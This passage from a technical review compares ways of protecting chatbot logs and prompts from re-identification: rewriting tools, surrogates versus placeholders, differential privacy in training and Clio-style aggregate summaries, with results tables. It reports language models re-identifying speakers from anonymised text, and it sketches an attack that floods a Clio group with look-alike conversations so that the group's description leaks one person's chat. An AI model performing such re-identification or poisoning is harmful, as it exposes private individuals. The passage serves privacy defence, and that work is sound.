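| Protection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Content kept |
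|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Iterative anonymizer, eight traits | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1, eight traits | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B, tailored list | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement under DP, strictest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

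The tailored list made the biggest difference. With the same eight traits, AURA and the iterative anonymizer protected about equally well, but AURA kept more of the content. RAT-Bench also found that an iterative anonymizer's performance is limited by the list of attributes it is given. The detailed one-step instructions covered what to preserve as well as what to change, which probably explains why they protected people less than the minimal instructions did.

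Rewriting with a tailored list loses about a quarter of the content, compared with about 4% for Presidio. Rewriting can also change what people said. Readers judged 87% of a sample of rewritten passages faithful to the original. Such changes may be tolerable in a survey of attitudes, but would not be in a medical record or a legal transcript.

The counts are small, so even if a method exposes nobody in 53 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 5.5%, since $(1 - 0.055)^{53} \approx 0.05$. The transcripts were also unusually easy to identify, so the counts are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting how many ordinary users an attacker could name. Nobody confirmed the identities with the speakers. Li, Wen and Li recommend testing a release against several attackers, because a new model may identify people these three missed.

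### The motivated intruder as a set of rules

Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, turned the UK regulator's test into a codebook, a set of instructions for a language model that checks prompts before they leave an organisation. The codebook uses European and German law to define personal data, special categories such as health, and trade secrets. The model estimates how many people in the world would fit the description in each prompt, and changes the text if the estimate is below five.

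The model starts with the least damaging change. It deletes sensitive details that the question does not need, then swaps names for consistent fictional ones, then replaces specific details with general ones, such as "the University of Oxford" with "a leading UK university". It redacts only if these changes are not enough. Finally, it checks the whole prompt to see whether the remaining details together identify someone.

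The researchers compared this gateway with Presidio on 127 prompts: 75 from public sources, 25 synthetic prompts dense with personal data, and 27 written to be difficult. The table gives the share of sensitive items each system removed.

| Sensitive item | Gateway | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Direct personal identifiers | 100% | 52.6% |
| Trade secrets stated outright | 97.6% | 28.8% |
| Trade secrets implied by context | 89.9% | 3.1% |

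Presidio has no entity type for trade secrets, so its low scores there were predictable. On the difficult prompts, the gateway dealt with 81.6% of the personal data. The failures came from long requests for career advice, in which the user's history both identified them and was their reason for asking. Human experts disagreed on whether some of the rewritten versions still identified one person.

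The scores also partly reflect Gemini 2.5 Pro's evaluation of its own work, since it both rewrote the prompts and helped detect what was left in them, although human experts checked the results. Nobody tried to identify the users with a search engine, as a real motivated intruder would, and the estimate of how many people fit the details comes from the model's memory.

On the difficult prompts, the gateway's rewritten text led to a badly degraded answer in 15% of cases, compared with 41% for Presidio. On the synthetic prompts, the gateway did worse, at 28% compared with Presidio's 16%. In one of these, a user asked about an error code in a named program. The gateway changed the program's name but kept the code, so the answer could only be generic. Grötzner and Tippe conclude that some technical questions can't be answered without the identifying detail, so no rewriting can avoid the trade-off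 between privacy and usefulness.

The gateway took an average of 14.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio, and cost about $0.019 per prompt. A million prompts a day would cost about $19,000.

The test also did not meet the main practical requirement, which is that a gateway must run on hardware the organisation trusts in order to protect a prompt. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs on Google's hardware, as a stand-in because the three small local models tried, the largest with 12 billion parameters, could not apply the rules. Those local models date from mid-2025. Li, Wen and Li got their best results from Qwen3.5 models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, which an organisation can run itself, so the gap between local and hosted models has probably narrowed.

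### Surrogates compared with placeholders

An organisation that only replaces the spans it finds must still choose what to replace them with. For SurrogateShield, Jathanna compared surrogates, such as false names, with placeholders, such as "[PERSON]", on 1,123 synthetic queries. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, queries with surrogates scored 94.9% of a perfect match with the originals, and queries with Presidio's placeholders scored 81.6%. These scores don't show whether surrogates lead to better replies, because a sentence with a false name will resemble the original more than one with "[PERSON]" even if the reply is no better.

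Jathanna also asked Claude Haiku to recover the original values from 100 queries. It recovered none of the 196 values replaced with surrogates and three of the 196 replaced with placeholders. The difference may be due to chance, since if the two methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would come from the same method a quarter of the time. Haiku had no web search, and recovering a replaced value is a different task from identifying the writer by the details that remain.

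SurrogateShield also lets some real data through by design. When a user asks for something nearby, such as a restaurant, it keeps the street and changes the house number by two to eight. The model can then give a useful answer, but the provider learns roughly where the user is. For queries on subjects such as abortion or domestic violence, the program replaces the location completely.

The Erlangen study gives a clearer test of surrogates and placeholders. Maier and colleagues showed a language model a document with one name replaced and asked it to choose the original from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. On the court judgments, the model was right 11% of the time with surrogates and 34% with placeholders. On the news and other texts, it was right 29% of the time with surrogates and 63% with placeholders. The researchers suggest that the model had memorized the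 published text, and that a false name distracted it while a placeholder did not.

An attacker who knows that the names are false can undo the advantage of surrogates over placeholders. Replacing every surrogate in the judgments and the news texts with "[PERSON]" reproduced the placeholder version character for character. Surrogates can still hide a name that the detector missed, but they don't protect the details around it.

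Which method kept the text more useful depended on the task. Surrogates worked much better for software that looks for names, because it does not recognise a placeholder as a name. Placeholders did less harm when software sorted passages by section, lowering the score by 0.038, compared with 0.072 for surrogates.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is applied to the training procedure, so it covers details with no fixed format, such as a mention of a paper mill, as well as phone numbers. It greatly reduced the extraction of personal data from the GPT-2 models that Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned. It has been unclear whether it works for larger models trained from scratch.

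Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has one billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee uses $\varepsilon = 2$ and applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence can make any result at most about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, apart from a tiny failure probability. The limit in the GPT-2 experiment was about 3,000 times. Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens of training text and found no sign that it could reproduce the next 50.

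The guarantee weakens for people who appear often. If a person's details are in $m$ sequences, the bound for all of them together is

$$\varepsilon_m = m\,\varepsilon,$$

so someone mentioned in ten sequences has a bound of 20, and $e^{20}$ is almost 500 million. Actual leakage may be far lower, but the mathematics no longer promises it. Removing duplicates and repeated names before training therefore still helps.

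Training with differential privacy lowers a model's quality. Google compared the abilities of VaultGemma, which was trained this way, to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. A company can reduce this loss by starting from a public model and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, although the effects varied widely in Szep and colleagues' experiments. Differential privacy in training also does not protect text that a user sends to a finished model, as Grötzner and Tippe point out, or the logs that the provider keeps.

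### Publishing summaries instead of conversations

An organisation may be able to learn how people use its chatbot without reading any conversations. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose, and its researchers described the system in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see a statement such as "users ask for help requesting medical leave", along with a count.

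Dana Whitlow's message would be hidden in that group if enough other people had asked about the same thing. RAT-Bench tested only the first step, the summarising prompt, and the attacker re-identified at most 4% of people. Grouping should lower the risk further.

Researchers published an attack on Clio in March 2026. Such an attack could exploit Clio's minimum number of accounts per group, which protects a person only if the other accounts belong to unrelated people. Someone who can add conversations to the logs could fill a group with text resembling one person's, and the group's description might then reflect the one real conversation in it. Clio's rules limit this risk in practice, but they don't put a mathematical bound on it as differential privacy does. Such a bound would require adding noise to the counts and limiting how much any one account can influence a description.

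Summaries also cover only the questions that someone chose in advance. They can't show why a particular reply went wrong, and they can't replace conversations as training data.

### Keeping less and sharing with fewer people

Deleting a conversation removes the identifiers that a filter missed and the quasi-identifiers it was never meant to find. Deletion works only if nobody has copied the text or trained a model on it. Grötzner and Tippe warn that litigation can override a provider's promise to delete data after, say, 30 days, as it did when OpenAI had to suspend its normal deletion. Short retention still limits how much data exists when a court order arrives. The oldest conversations in the sample that the New York court ordered OpenAI to produce were almost three years old.

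Restricting access reduces the number of people who could recognise someone, and a contract can forbid them to try. Restricted access may also keep text out of the training data of other companies' models. In the Erlangen test with ten candidate names, the model was right 63% of the time on widely copied texts, but placeholders gave it no real advantage on the German letters, which are available only under restrictions. The names in the letters were invented, however, so the model could not have known them.

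Access restrictions make research harder to check, because other researchers can't repeat tests on data they aren't allowed to see. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that much of the work on de-identifying clinical notes uses private hospital data, and that a standard public benchmark had been "temporarily unavailable" for two years.

### Which gap each protection closes

| Protection | Missed spans | Quasi-identifiers | Memorization | Main cost |
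|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads context | Fewer than with Presidio | Mostly left in | Only of what it removes | False finds, weaker on rare names and some scripts |
| Ensemble of 13 detectors | Very few names missed in European text | Mostly left in | Only of what it removes | Removes 7% to 38% of harmless words |
| Rewriting with a tailored list | Mostly closed | Largely closed | Not tested | About a quarter of the content, some altered meaning |
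| Codebook gateway | Mostly closed | Mostly closed, not tested with web search | Not tested | 14 seconds per prompt and a strong local model |
| Surrogates | Harder to spot | Left in | Not tested | False facts in the text |
| Differential privacy in training | Limits what the model learns from them | Limits what the model learns from them | Bounded for each record | Lower model quality |
| Aggregate summaries | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Closed if nobody trains on the logs | No individual conversations to study |
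| Short retention | Closed once the text is gone | Closed once the text is gone | Closed only if deletion comes before training | Lost data, and courts can suspend deletion |
| Restricted access | Fewer readers | Fewer readers | Closed only if access to the model is restricted too | Outsiders can't check the results |
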